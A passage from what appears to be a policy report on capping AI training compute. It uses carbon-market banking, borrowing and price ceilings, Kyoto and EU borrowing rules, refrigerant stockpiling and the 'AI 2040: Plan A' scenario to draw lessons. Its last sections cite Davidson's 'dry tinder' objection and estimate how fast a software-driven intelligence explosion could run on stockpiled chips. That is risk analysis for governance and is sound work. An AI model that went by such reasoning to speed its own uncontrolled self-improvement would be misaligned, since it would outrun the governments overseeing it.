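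RGGI has also cut its caps to make up for allowances that firms had saved. Resources' *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative Will See Improvements* describes how the states spread each cut over several years. From 2021 to 2025 they issued about 19 million fewer allowances a year, 95 million in all. Like Europe's stability reserve, this reduces new supply but lets firms keep the allowances they hold. In 2025 firms held about 67 million spare allowances, nearly a year's cap, but the states decided against another adjustment and relied on the steeper decline in the cap. Argus reports that allowance prices fell by almost 9 per cent on the day of the announcement, as traders reacted to that decision and the second reserve tier.

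### Why prices tend to reach a limit

Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues argued in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2019) that a carbon price will usually end up at its floor or its ceiling. They studied California's market using only information available before it opened. Economic growth, the weather and other climate policies could change emissions by far more than any politically acceptable allowance price could. If emissions turned out low, allowances would go unsold even at the floor price, and if they turned out high, firms would still be short of allowances at the ceiling.

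Recent prices fit this fairly well. California's price was at or near its floor for the first half of 2026, and RGGI's rose past its soft ceiling. Banking can keep the price between the floor and the ceiling for a while, because firms that can save allowances also care about later prices. If traders expected the price to end at either the $27.94 floor or the $102.52 ceiling, and ignored interest, a price of $32.88 would imply about a 7 per cent chance of the ceiling.

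Demand for compute is even harder to predict than emissions, and an allowance price that added a few per cent to the cost of training would do little to slow growth in demand. With a fixed compute cap and a moderate price ceiling, the allowance price would probably reach the ceiling soon and stay there.

Stranlund, Murphy and Spraggon tested price controls and banking in laboratory markets in 2014, both separately and together. Each made prices steadier, which agrees with Cason and Gangadharan's results on banking and Holt and Shobe's on price collars. But together they let firms buy extra allowances at the ceiling price and save them for later. A firm would do this if it expected the ceiling to rise by more than the rate of interest, or expected the government to abolish the ceiling.

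### What a ceiling would cost a developer

Suppose the regulator sells extra compute allowances at $100 per 10²¹ FLOP. That is $1 million for an allowance of 10²⁵ FLOP, or $10 million for one of Alder's units. If Alder bought all the allowances for a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the ceiling, they would cost

(2 × 10²⁷ / 10²¹) × $100 = $200 million.

A run of that size needs about 640,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, or 1.4 billion chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, the chips cost $2.8 billion, and the allowances add only 7 per cent. The allowances would cost about 2 per cent of the $9 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2025. If Alder had $9 billion and bought every allowance at the ceiling, it could pay for a run of about 60 units, three times the yearly cap for both developers combined, with only $600 million of the money going to allowances.

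A hard ceiling makes the cap work like a fee once developers want more allowances at the ceiling price than the regulator has issued. In the earlier example, 200 allowances would have traded at $2 million each. With a $1 million ceiling, developers want 220, so the regulator sells 20 extra and the price is $1 million from the first day. If demand at that price then grows fivefold, developers want 1,100 and the regulator sells 900 extra. Cutting the cap to 100 would affect only how much money the government collected. Developers would still use 1,100 allowances, buying 1,000 of them at the ceiling price.

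Once that happens, the rules on banking hardly matter. Alder would not need to save units for two years, because it could buy 10 units for $100 million on the day it wanted them. A cheap hard ceiling is therefore a larger loophole than banking, and a ban on banking would not close it.

A higher ceiling would help, but only if it were much higher. California's ceiling is about three times the market price. If the ceiling were three times a $2 million allowance price, allowances for a run of 20 units would cost $1.2 billion at the ceiling, less than half the cost of the chips. To double the cost of the run, the regulator would have to charge about $1,400 per 10²¹ FLOP. It would also have to keep raising the price to offset better algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year and the ceiling rose by 7 per cent annually, as RGGI's triggers do, the ceiling price per unit of effective compute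 would fall by about 64 per cent a year.

### A limited reserve for compute

A soft ceiling at least limits how much extra compute the regulator can sell. The table scales the American reserves to Alder and Birch's cap of 20 units a year. It starts from the 20-unit run that Alder could make with one year's allowances plus half its allowances from two earlier years, and it assumes Alder buys the entire reserve at $10 million a unit.

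| Reserve modelled on | Share of a year's cap | Units | Cost | Alder's largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | – | – | – | 20 |
| RGGI in 2026 | About a tenth | 2 | $20 million | 22 |
| RGGI in 2027 | About a third | 6.7 | $67 million | 26.7 |
| California in 2026 | About half | 10 | $100 million | 30 |

A reserve of RGGI's present size would do little harm in any one year, but RGGI refills its reserve every January, and firms can keep what they buy. If Alder bought 2 units in each of three years, it would have 6 more for its run. California's reserve would add as much to Alder's allowances as two years of saving. The regulator could limit each developer's purchases, as RGGI does at its auctions, or sell only to firms that had used up their own allowances, as California does at its ceiling.

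The larger problem is political. Demand for compute would probably keep rising, so developers would empty the reserve as soon as they could and then ask for a bigger one. RGGI's states responded to high prices by adding a second tier to their reserve.

A price floor has fewer drawbacks than a ceiling. If the regulator auctions more allowances than developers need, a floor keeps the surplus out of developers' accounts. Suppose developers want 150 of 200 allowances at a floor of $500,000. The regulator keeps the other 50, and under RGGI's new rule it would cancel them. Without a floor, developers could buy those 50 for very little and save them for later.

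### A ceiling closed to frontier runs

The regulator could sell extra allowances at a fixed price for serving customers and running small experiments, but not for the largest training runs. This follows Weitzman's logic, since harm probably rises steadily with ordinary use but steeply with the size of the largest run. California restricts who may buy from its reserve, although it doesn't restrict how buyers use the allowances.

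The difficulty is that buying ceiling allowances for other uses frees ordinary allowances for training. Alder has 35 ordinary units but needs 4 units a year to keep its customers, which limited its largest run to 31. If it can buy those 4 units at the ceiling for $40 million, it can put all 35 ordinary units into the run. The run is then 4 units larger, even though Alder uses no ceiling allowances for training.

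Birch could do the same. To sell Alder all 10 of its units, Birch would normally have to stop computing for a year. If it could buy allowances at the ceiling price for ordinary work, it could replace most of those units for up to $100 million and ask Alder for slightly more. A ceiling restricted to ordinary work would therefore make it much easier for one developer to collect the industry's ordinary allowances.

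Two separate classes of allowance would prevent this. Frontier runs would need frontier allowances, which the regulator would issue in a fixed number and never sell at a ceiling price. Other computing would need ordinary allowances, which could have a ceiling price if the regulator wanted one. A mistake about demand for chatbots would then affect the ordinary class without enlarging the biggest run.

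The regulator would still have to enforce the boundary between the classes. A developer could use ordinary allowances to generate training data for a frontier model, or split one large run into pieces that each looked ordinary, unless the regulator counted a model's whole training history. If the regulator already did this, adding a per-run limit would require little more oversight.

### A holding limit for Alder

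A limit like California's would restrain Alder more than the 3 per cent figure suggests. Three per cent of the 20-unit cap is 0.6 units, and Alder would also get an exemption for its own compliance. If the exemption equals the previous year's use, Alder can normally hold 10.6 units, but such an exemption shrinks as a firm saves more. In the two years when Alder saves half its allowances, it uses only 5 units a year, so the exemption falls to 5. At the start of the third year it could hold only 5.6 units, and it would have to sell or give up the rest.

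The outcome then depends on when Alder has to show its allowances. If it could train first and hand in allowances at any time during the year, it could repeatedly fill its account and empty it. Four rounds of 5.6 units would cover a run of more than 22 units. To prevent this, the regulator would have to require all the allowances for a run before training started, or count those Alder had already handed in toward its limit. It would also have to count allowances that a cloud company or investor held on Alder's behalf.

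The drawback of a limit is that it reduces trade. A simpler limit of 12 units would hold Alder's run to 12 units instead of 35. In an ordinary year, Alder wants to use 14 units and Birch only 6, so Alder would like to buy 4 units, or 40 allowances, but the limit lets it buy only 20. If each successive allowance is worth $100,000 less to either firm than the one before, the next allowance after those 20 would be worth $4 million to Alder and nothing to Birch. The 20 blocked trades would have gained the two firms about $40 million in total, a tenth of the value of the year's allowances at $2 million each.

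Carbon markets can work with holding limits because they have many firms. In RGGI's March auction, 34 bidders won allowances, and the largest power company accounted for 18 per cent of expected demand. A frontier compute market might have five or six serious buyers. If two of them reached their limits, a seller would have few other buyers, and one large order could move the price sharply. Financial traders could buy when developers couldn't, but they might also store allowances for a developer planning a large run, so they would need tight limits too. California allows a trader to buy 4 per cent of an auction, which here would be 0.8 units a year if the regulator auctioned all 20. Ten traders could still collect 8 units and sell them to Alder just before its run, unless Alder's own holding limit prevented this.

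## Borrowing under the Kyoto Protocol and European climate law

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, a country that exceeded its emissions limit had to make up the excess plus 30 per cent in the next period. Canada was on course to exceed its limit by more than a quarter, and it left the treaty 16 days before the first period ended. European Union countries may also borrow, but only a small percentage of the next year's allocation. A developer that borrowed compute allowances might escape its debt much as Canada did, and it would still have the model it had trained. If a compute cap allowed borrowing, the loans should be small and only for finishing training runs that needed slightly more compute than planned.

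### The exchange rate between years

Firms that can borrow permits freely often pollute too much in early periods. Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, derived this result from a model in which firms can move emissions between periods. Because money earns interest, a cost paid next year is less of a burden than the same cost paid now, so firms put off cutting their emissions.

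Suppose a regulator issues 200 compute allowances in each of two years, and using an allowance does $2 million of harm in either year. Each allowance used in a year is worth $5,000 less to developers than the one before, and the 200th is worth $2 million. Issuing 200 a year is therefore right, because the last allowance is worth as much as the harm it does. If the interest rate is 10 per cent, giving up a $2 million allowance next year costs developers only $1.82 million in today's money, so they borrow until next year's price is 10 per cent above this year's. They borrow about 19, using 219 in the first year and 181 in the second. They gain about $1.7 million, but the harm from 19 allowances comes a year sooner, which costs society about $3.5 million.

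Kling and Rubin's remedy, "modified banking", is an exchange rate between years. Write R for the number of next year's allowances that a developer gives up for each one it borrows, and p₁ and p₂ for the two years' prices. Developers borrow until

p₁ = R × p₂ / (1 + r).

The regulator wants each year's price to equal the harm from one more allowance, h₁ this year and h₂ next year. Both conditions hold when

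R = (1 + r) × h₁ / h₂.

In the example, h₁ equals h₂, so R is 1.1. A developer that borrows 10 allowances owes 11 and no longer gains by borrowing. The same rate applies to saving, so 10 saved allowances become 11.

In their survey of this literature, *The Dynamics of Pollution Permits*, Hasegawa and Salant (2015) note that the regulator must also issue the right number of allowances. Kling and Rubin warn that their scheme works only if the harm from one more unit rises along the same straight line every year. Harm that jumps once a training run passes a threshold doesn't meet that condition.

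Leiby and Rubin extended the idea in 2001 to pollutants that accumulate. According to Hasegawa and Salant, Leiby and Rubin count all the harm a tonne does while it lasts, discounting later harm for both interest and natural decay. If a tonne does $100 of harm in its first year, and interest and decay are each 5 per cent a year, the discounted total is about $1,000.

For carbon dioxide, this reasoning can bring the exchange rate back to one for one. If the harm comes decades from now and depends only on total emissions, a tonne emitted next year does the same harm as one emitted today, but the harm is a year closer when it is emitted, so h₂ equals (1 + r) × h₁ and R equals 1.

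For compute, the formula gives a sensible result for saved allowances but an odd one for loans. If better algorithms made each allowance three times as harmful next year, R would be 1.1/3, or about 0.37. Saved allowances would lose 63 per cent of their value in a year, and a developer that borrowed 10 would have to repay fewer than 4. The formula is based on small changes in harm and on the assumption that everybody repays, so a regulator could reasonably use it to reduce saved allowances but not to set loan repayments.

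Leiby and Rubin admit that a regulator would need a lot of information to set the rate, including how the harm from one more unit changes over time. They suggest that the regulator might prefer to issue the right number of allowances each period and not allow banking or borrowing. That is good advice for a compute regulator, which would know far less about harm than an air pollution regulator.

### Borrowing through late deadlines

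Firms can often borrow even where the rules don't provide for it. Hasegawa and Salant point out that no emissions market requires firms to hold enough allowances to cover their emissions at every moment. A firm can emit first and acquire the allowances before the deadline. California has three-year compliance periods, so a firm can cover most of its first-year emissions with allowances from the third year, provided it hands in allowances for 30 per cent of its emissions each year.

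In a compute market, a three-year period would be a larger loophole than an ordinary loan. Alder could use 30 units on a training run in the first January, when it had received only 10. A Californian down payment would require 9 units at the end of that year, which Alder could surrender from its first allocation. Its next two allocations would leave it with the 21 units it still owed. As with a holding limit, the regulator would have to demand the allowances before training started or set much shorter periods.

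The Waxman-Markey climate bill, which passed the US House of Representatives in 2009 but never became law, would have explicitly allowed borrowing. Firms could have used the next year's allowances without interest, and allowances from two to five years ahead with interest.

### Kyoto's loan at 30 per cent

The Kyoto Protocol limited the emissions of 38 developed and former communist countries. Each received tradeable allowances for 2008 to 2012, one per tonne. Under a compliance decision published in 2005 by the UNFCCC, the United Nations climate convention, a country would lose 1.3 allowances from its second-period allocation for every tonne it emitted above its limit after trading. Over five years, this penalty is equivalent to interest of about 5.4 per cent a year, close to what Kling and Rubin's formula would give for ordinary interest rates and steady harm.

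UNFCCC's draft decision, *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), describes how emissions limits were enforced. After experts had reviewed the final year's emissions, a country had 100 days to buy any allowances it still needed. A ten-member enforcement branch then decided whether the country had exceeded its limit. If members could not agree, a decision needed three-quarters of the votes, including a majority of members from developed countries and a majority of those from developing countries. A country that had exceeded its limit had three months to submit a plan for meeting the next one, and it could not sell allowances until the branch restored its right to do so.

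The enforcement branch could not impose a fine or limit the size of the loan. It would collect the debt from a second-period allocation that countries had not yet negotiated, so a country in debt could hold out for a more generous one. Setting the penalty rate for later periods also required a new amendment. Saudi Arabia wanted the compliance rules adopted by amendment from the start, but countries adopted them by ordinary decision, which left doubt about whether the penalties were legally binding.

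No country ever made a repayment under the Kyoto Protocol's borrowing rule. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, found that nine of the 36 countries that took part throughout emitted more than their limits. All nine bought enough allowances or credits to comply, so they had nothing to repay.

### Canada's exit

Canada's limit for the five years was 2,792 million tonnes. In 2009 Environment Canada projected that the country would exceed it by 802 million tonnes. With the 30 per cent addition, Canada would have owed 1,043 million tonnes, more than a third of its next allocation, had that been the same size.

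In December 2011 Peter Kent, Canada's environment minister, announced that the country would withdraw from Kyoto. The $14 billion he said this would save was the cost of buying carbon credits abroad, according to the *Globe and Mail* story summarised in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Canada Formally Abandons Kyoto Protocol on Climate Change* (2011). Maclean's reported that Kent called the money "penalties", but Kyoto had no such fines. He blamed the previous government for agreeing to targets without a plan to meet them. Anyone who lends to a government risks not being repaid, because the politicians who have to repay may not be the ones who borrowed.

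Kyoto required one year's notice, so Canada's withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012. The enforcement branch could judge a country's total only after the period ended on 31 December. *Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol* (UNFCCC, 2014), a Compliance Committee paper, quotes lawyers who concluded that the branch would no longer have jurisdiction over Canada at that point, except perhaps to declare it in breach. In April 2012, while still a member, Canada told the committee that it saw "little value in further engagement". When the branch met in July 2013, its members couldn't agree even to consider the matter.

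The Kyoto Protocol did not make clear which duties, if any, a country kept after leaving. By contrast, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a state that leaves to meet the financial and contractual obligations it built up as a member. A compute treaty that allowed borrowing would need a similar clause. It would also need checks during each period, since a country could otherwise use several years of extra compute and leave before anyone counted it. Even then, other governments would have to rely on trade sanctions or diplomatic pressure to make the country repay the allowances it had borrowed.

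### Thirteen billion spare allowances

While Canada was short of allowances, other countries had far more than they could use. Carbon Market Watch put the surplus from the first period at over 13 billion tonnes. Russia held 5.8 billion, Ukraine 2.6 billion and Poland 0.8 billion. Canada's projected shortfall was about 6 per cent of the total surplus.

Most of the surplus was "hot air", meaning allowances for emissions that had already disappeared when communist economies collapsed. Shishlov and colleagues estimate that the countries beat their combined target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, and that 2.2 billion of that was hot air. The limits were so loose overall that the good compliance record is weak evidence of how countries would behave under strict limits.

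Countries could carry all their unused national allowances into the second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020, but they used few of them. Russia accepted no emissions limit for that period, and the European Union and several other likely buyers said they wouldn't purchase the old surplus. The Paris Agreement, which governs countries' climate targets from 2021, made no provision for carrying the surplus forward again. Countries also agreed under the UNFCCC in 2012 that any country tightening its second-period target must take fewer new allowances or cancel some, so that the tighter target would not just create more spare allowances.

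### European limits on borrowing

The EU's Effort Sharing rules set national limits on emissions that fall mostly outside its carbon market, such as those from cars, heating and farms. By 2030, Germany must cut these emissions by 50 per cent from 2005 levels and Bulgaria by 10 per cent, according to Clean Energy Wire. Each country receives a smaller allocation every year.

From 2013 to 2020, a country could borrow up to 5 per cent of its next year's allocation. A 2018 regulation raised this limit to 10 per cent for 2021 to 2025 and returned it to 5 per cent for 2026 to 2029, according to legalblog.ie's *Emission Reductions [EU]*. The regulation allowed no borrowing in 2030, the last year. The Öko-Institut (2024), a German research institute, notes that a 2023 revision changed details of these rules.

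Borrowing within the limit carries no interest. A country that emits more than this allows must make up 1.08 tonnes for each excess tonne and can't sell allocations until it complies. The European Commission allocates Belgium 57.0 million tonnes for 2026 and 53.6 million for 2027. At the 5 per cent limit, Belgium could borrow 2.7 million tonnes from 2027 and emit 59.7 million in 2026, leaving 50.9 million for 2027. If it emitted another 2 million tonnes in 2026, it would also have to make up 2.16 million.

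Under European climate law, a country can borrow each year to help repay what it borrowed the year before, but it can never owe more than the permitted share of one year's allocation. This limit is a much better safeguard than Kyoto's 30 per cent addition to the debt. The EU also has a court that can order governments to comply, and leaving the EU to avoid an emissions debt would make no sense.

The European Commission reports that every member state met its obligations in every year from 2013 to 2020. After each annual review, countries had four months to borrow, buy allocations or buy international credits. The record therefore shows that these options worked as a set, but not how much borrowing contributed.

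The current period will be a harder test. The European Commission will check compliance for 2021 to 2025 together in 2027, and for 2026 to 2030 in 2032, so a country that exceeded its limit in 2021 will not be checked for six years. The Öko-Institut expects more demand for spare allocations than before, partly because countries are not cutting emissions fast enough. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) adapts the EU's registry to the revised rules.

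### A borrower that keeps the model

Developers that meant to repay would have less reason to borrow allowances than polluters do. Allowances would probably rise in price and, as algorithms improved, support more effective compute each year, so these developers would usually prefer to save them. The developers that did want to borrow would include some that believed one model would decide the race and others that didn't expect to repay.

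Charging interest could make default more likely. Suppose Alder borrows 5 units, or 50 allowances, and allowances cost $4 million each next year. Repaying one for one would cost $200 million, and repaying with Kyoto's 30% interest would cost $260 million. If the fine for default is $450 million and Alder thinks there is a 50% chance that the government will impose it, the expected fine is $225 million. Alder would then repay an interest-free loan but default on one with Kyoto's interest.

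If the regulator gives allowances away for free, it can collect the debt without Alder's help by issuing Alder 5 units next year instead of 10. But Alder might move its computing abroad, or go bankrupt and sell the model to a new company. If the regulator auctioned the allowances, it would have no free allocation to reduce.

Alder could also ask the government to forgive the debt. By then, hundreds of millions of people or the armed forces might be using its model, and ministers might fear that enforcing the debt would help a foreign rival. If the model could speed up AI research, Alder might soon be further ahead and even harder to discipline. The Los Angeles regulator took power stations out of its smog market when electricity was short, and those power stations had much less to offer than a developer with the world's best model would.

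Even full repayment comes too late to prevent the peak and can at most slow Alder's next model, although it is enough for Amazon when a customer overdraws cloud credits.

### Collateral and suspension

A regulator could demand a deposit before lending allowances. If the price of an allowance might rise fivefold from $2 million, Alder would need to deposit $500 million to cover 50 of them. That would protect the regulator against an ordinary bankruptcy. But a developer with a $9 billion research budget could afford to lose the deposit, and might choose to if it thought the model would put it permanently ahead.

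Chips would be better collateral because the regulator could take back computing capacity as well as money. About 40,000 H100-equivalents running for a year would use 5 units. If Alder failed to repay, the regulator could switch off that many of its chips for a year. But a developer under a binding cap may have many idle chips, and losing those would affect it little. The regulator would have to switch off chips that Alder was using, or so many that Alder had no spare ones left.

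Suspending the right to run the model withholds the benefit of borrowing, unlike Kyoto's suspension, which stopped countries from selling allowances when Canada had none to spare. For compute, the suspension should begin as soon as training ends and last until the developer repays. If the regulator waited for a default, it would have to withdraw a model that customers had come to depend on.

This suspension removes most of the reason to borrow for a race, because Alder can't use the model until it has repaid. But the suspension is hard to enforce, because Alder could copy the model to another data centre or use it secretly for research. Before the suspension began, Alder could also use a nearly finished version to generate training data for a smaller model. The regulator would need inspectors with access to Alder's computers, which is much more than it needs to count allowances.

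### Loans for small overruns

A limit on the size of loans needs far less policing. Alder's largest possible run was 35 units when it could borrow 5 units. If it could borrow only 5 per cent of its next 10-unit allocation, its largest run would be 30.5 units, and at 10 per cent it would be 31. Default would then matter much less, because Alder would gain little compute from it.

The regulator could also restrict loans to unforeseen overruns, such as those caused by faulty chips. To identify these, it could compare the final total with the estimate the developer filed before training began. Developers would be tempted to file low estimates to qualify for a loan, but limiting each developer to one loan every two years would make that less worthwhile.

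Many overruns don't require borrowing. If Alder discovers in January that it miscounted December's compute, a grace period like Kyoto's 100 days would let it buy leftover allowances for the previous year. If it runs short of allowances during training, it can try to buy more from Birch, or save a checkpoint and wait for its next allocation.

The best case for lending is a training run that would make people safer and can't wait. Suppose Alder finds that a model already in public use helps people attack computer networks. Alder plans to use 2 units to retrain the model, but by mid-December it has used them all and needs another 0.2. Birch has nothing left to sell. Alder could wait until January, but its customers would have to use the faulty model or do without one for two weeks. A loan of 0.2 units, 2 per cent of Alder's next allocation, would let it finish the retraining.

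Transport & Environment, a campaign group, defends limited borrowing by European governments on similar grounds. It accepts that a country may need to borrow while it waits for a big measure to take effect, or to deal with unforeseen events, but wants the amounts kept within an acceptable scale.

Developers would stretch the definition of a safety run, since retraining often makes a model more capable too. The regulator could require an outside evaluator to confirm the danger and could refuse loans for any model larger than the one it would replace. Alternatively, it could avoid lending by issuing 19.8 units instead of 20 at the start of the year and keeping 0.2 for emergencies. That would be enough for Alder's retraining, unless Birch had an emergency in the same month. Neither developer would owe any units afterwards.

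## Stockpiles outside the allowance system: refrigerants and AI chips

American refrigerant allowances expire every 31 December, but the refrigerant can be stored. Companies imported heavily in 2021, the year before the allowances began, and at the end of 2025 they still held about one and a half times the yearly limit. AI chips also keep for years. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 proposal for slowing AI development, would let companies build up a vast legal stock of chips while restricting the AI they could develop. If the restrictions collapsed, far more computing power would be available at once than any developer could get by saving allowances. If hardware had been limited too, computing power would grow only as fast as factories could build chips. A compute cap that might collapse therefore needs to limit hardware as well as its use.

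### Refrigerant that outlasts its allowance

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are powerful greenhouse gases used to cool refrigerators and air conditioners. A 2020 law requires the United States to cut its production and supply of them by 85 per cent by 2036. The EPA rule that implements the law, *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (Federal Register, 2021), created tradeable allowances for each calendar year from 2022. AHRI's *Summary* (2023), a trade association's guide to the rule, notes that firms can't bank these allowances.

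A firm needs allowances to make or import HFCs, in proportion to how much each gas warms the climate. A tonne of HFC-125 requires 3,500 allowances, compared with 675 for HFC-32. Nobody needs an allowance to store the gas or to put it in an air conditioner. A firm with spare allowances in December can therefore import a tank of gas and sell it three years later. In effect it has banked the allowances, though it has to buy the gas early and pay to store it.

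EPA's *Analysis of HFC Allocation Program Data for 2022-2025* (2026) shows how much gas firms bought and kept. The table gives the amounts in millions of allowances' worth of gas. New supply is production plus imports minus exports. The 2025 figures are preliminary.

| Year | Limit | New supply | Stock at year's end | Stock as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 309 | – | – |
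| 2021 | None | 461 | – | – |
| 2022 | 273.5 | 255.4 | 380.3 | 1.4 |
| 2023 | 273.5 | 255.3 | 348.5 | 1.3 |
| 2024 | 181.5 | 171.8 | 286.8 | 1.6 |
| 2025 | 181.5 | 170.1 | 278.5 | 1.5 |

Supply rose by 49 per cent in 2021. (EPA writes "by 150 percent", but its table shows a rise to about 150 per cent of the 2020 level.) American production fell that year, so the whole increase came from net imports, which rose from about 81 million to 273 million. EPA sees significant evidence of stockpiling. The increase in supply was more than four times the gap between 2020 supply and the first yearly limit, so the extra gas could have delayed the limit's effect for four years.

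Firms stockpiled refrigerants before the first limit but not before the next cut. They drew down their stocks in 2023, although they knew that the limit would fall by a third in January 2024. By 2023 they needed allowances for anything they added. Supply was about 7 per cent below the limit, so they could have stored a little more, but far less than they had bought in 2021. The rule was weakest in the year between the law and the first allowances, when firms could stockpile without them.

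Stockpiles softened the 2024 cut in the limit. Excluding recycled gas, new supply plus the fall in stocks came to about 287 million in 2023 and 234 million in 2024, so the amount reaching users fell by about 19 per cent when the limit fell by 34 per cent. Stocks have shrunk since 2022, but more slowly than the limit. The stocks firms held at the end of 2025 would cover three years at the limit that begins in 2029.

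In 2024, the year of the cut, EPA found sellers offering standard cylinders of R-410A, a common air-conditioning refrigerant, at a third of the expected price. EPA doesn't explain why. Sales from stock probably helped lower the price, but buyers also knew that another rule would restrict R-410A in most new home air conditioners from 2025.

Europe's experience suggests that a stockpile delays a price rise without preventing it. Since 2015 companies have needed a yearly quota to put HFCs on the European Union's market. Importers brought in unusually large amounts in 2014, before the quotas began, which is probably one reason prices moved little at first. In 2018 the EU cut the total quota from 93 to 63 per cent of its baseline, and prices of common refrigerants rose several-fold in 2017 and 2018 before falling back.

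### Swaps and exemptions

A stockpile is useful only if it contains what people will want later. According to EPA's *2022 HFC Data Hub*, at the end of 2022 firms held about a year's supply of HFC-134a but nearly 17 years' supply of HFC-143a, an ingredient of some commercial refrigerants. HFC-143a was one of the best gases to buy before allowances were required, because each tonne would later need 4,470 of them.

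Firms exchange old gas for gas that sells better by exporting the old gas and using the allowances they get back. EPA refunds allowances for exports even if the firm acquired the gas before 2022 and never needed an allowance for it. Among refunded exports with a recorded purchase date, the share bought before 2022 rose from 5 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in 2025, weighted by warming effect. The total in the country doesn't rise, because each refund matches an export. A chip permit system that allowed similar swaps would have to count computing capacity rather than chips, or developers could replace old chips with far better ones.

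Imported air conditioners that are already filled with refrigerant need no allowances. The nearest equivalent for AI is a model trained abroad. A national compute cap that ignored such models would encourage developers to train in other countries and import the finished models.

### Why chips make a longer-lasting reserve

A tonne of refrigerant can fill air conditioners only once, but a chip can compute every day for years. Limiting the number of new chips each year therefore lets total capacity grow until old chips wear out as fast as new ones arrive.

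Suppose Alder receives permits for 79,000 new H100-equivalents a year, enough to compute 10 units annually, and each chip lasts five years. In the fifth year Alder has 395,000 chips and can compute 50 units a year, although the yearly number of permits never grew. It could complete a 10-unit run in 73 days. If Alder also needs allowances and receives only 10 units of them a year, with no banking, the extra chips let it finish sooner but don't let it compute more than 10 units a year.

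The refrigerant rule resembles the hardware permits more than the allowances, since it limits what firms make and import. If a government announced that chip permits would begin in a year, developers would likewise order as many chips as they could before then. Those chips could be a larger reserve than several years of saved allowances. Chip factories can't expand as quickly as refrigerant imports did in 2021, but large developers could still outbid other buyers for the available chips.

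### Permits for chips and robots in Plan A

Thomas Larsen and five co-authors published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The AI Futures Project announced it in *AI 2040*, which describes it as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. They monitor each other's data centres, and companies must publish their AI research.

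The agreement in the scenario limits growth in the production of robots and computing hardware to fourfold a year. Buteau's *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast* explains that governments auction permits and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and a robot permit costs around $200,000.

Summaries of the plan give different growth limits. Rodriguez and Cox write that countries limit growth to one doubling a year through cap-and-trade in compute. They may mean growth of the economy, or growth in the later years of the plan. In the scenario's supplement, the stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then between 1.3-fold and twofold a year until 2040. The fivefold rate exceeds the fourfold limit, perhaps because the permits begin only around 2032.

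Permits for 80 million robots at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion, roughly enough to pay the scenario's 2032 dividend of $45,000 to each of about 340 million Americans. A government with that much revenue at stake would find it hard to stop issuing permits, even if the growing stock of hardware began to look dangerous.

Five billion H100-equivalents is about 250 times Epoch AI's estimate of today's world total. If they could all train one model at 40 per cent of full speed, they would perform 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second. They would finish Alder's 35-unit run, the largest it could do with saved, bought and borrowed allowances, in half an hour. Chips in many separate data centres could not work together that efficiently, but even a hundredth of them could do the run in about two days.

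All of this capacity would be legal, and it could grow even if companies saved no permits. Plan A relies on monitoring to stop companies from using the chips to train forbidden models.

The scenario leaves out consumer electronics at first. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that, under the scenario, governments might have to bring consumer chips into cap-and-trade or require designs that can't train AI if production of those chips were heading for about twice the present level.

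Dividing up the permits would be difficult. A limit per head of population would reduce China's lead in robots, while a limit based on existing numbers would preserve it. The two countries would also have to agree on what counts as a robot.

### The "dry tinder" objection

Tom Davidson's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (Forethought) argues that Plan A could make its own failure much more dangerous. It compares the growing stock of chips to flammable buildings in a city, and an intelligence explosion to a fire outside the city's gates.

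An intelligence explosion could begin once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers. They would find better algorithms, letting the same chips run more capable AI researchers that would find the next improvements sooner. Progress accelerates if research speeds up by more than the remaining problems get harder. When this happens without new chips, the explosion is software-driven. Nobody has observed one, and it may not happen if improvements become too hard to find or the experiments need more computing power than exists.

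More compute would speed up the process, since AI researchers run on chips and so do their experiments. Davidson's calculation begins in 2030, when the agreement largely pauses software progress but lets compute grow. In the supplement's units, compute grows by 0.7 powers of ten a year for three years:

10^(3 × 0.7) = 10^2.1, or roughly 100-fold by the start of 2033.

It grows by another 0.7 in 2033, and Davidson assumes 0.2 a year for the next six years:

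10^(0.7 + 6 × 0.2) = 10^1.9, or roughly another 100-fold by 2040.

Davidson reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the agreement broke down in 2033, after two tenfold increases, the explosion would be 5² = 25 times faster than in 2030. In 2040, after four, it would be 5⁴ = 625 times faster, which Davidson rounds to 600. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

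Published algorithms add to the risk from the stock of chips. In the scenario, companies publish their new algorithms, and an international body bans those it considers too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could adopt all the banned algorithms at once. During the 2030s, more companies and countries would also have enough chips and software to start an intelligence explosion, and each might be tempted to start one for fear that another would do so first.

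### How much depends on the assumptions

The fivefold estimate matters most because the calculation applies it four times. The table shows how long an explosion would take if it would have taken a year with 2030's compute.

| Speed-up from each tenfold rise in compute | If the agreement broke down in 2033 | If it broke down in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 23 days |
| 3 times | 6 weeks | 4.5 days |
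| 5 times | 15 days | 14 hours |

Compute growth is also uncertain. Davidson uses the middle of the supplement's range for the years after 2033. The explosion in 2040 would be about 240 times faster at the low end of the range and about 1,600 times faster at the high end.

Some work also takes time however many chips are available. A researcher whose experiments take a week can run more of them at once, but must still wait a week to use the results. If delays like this make up a tenth of the original year, they still take 37 days, so the explosion lasts at least five weeks even if everything else goes 625 times faster. In 2033 it would last about seven weeks. Davidson's shortest times therefore require AI researchers to avoid nearly every delay.

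But five weeks would still be a very short time for governments to respond to a series of new models. The objection holds even if the figure of 600 is far too high.

### Destroying chips to protect the agreement

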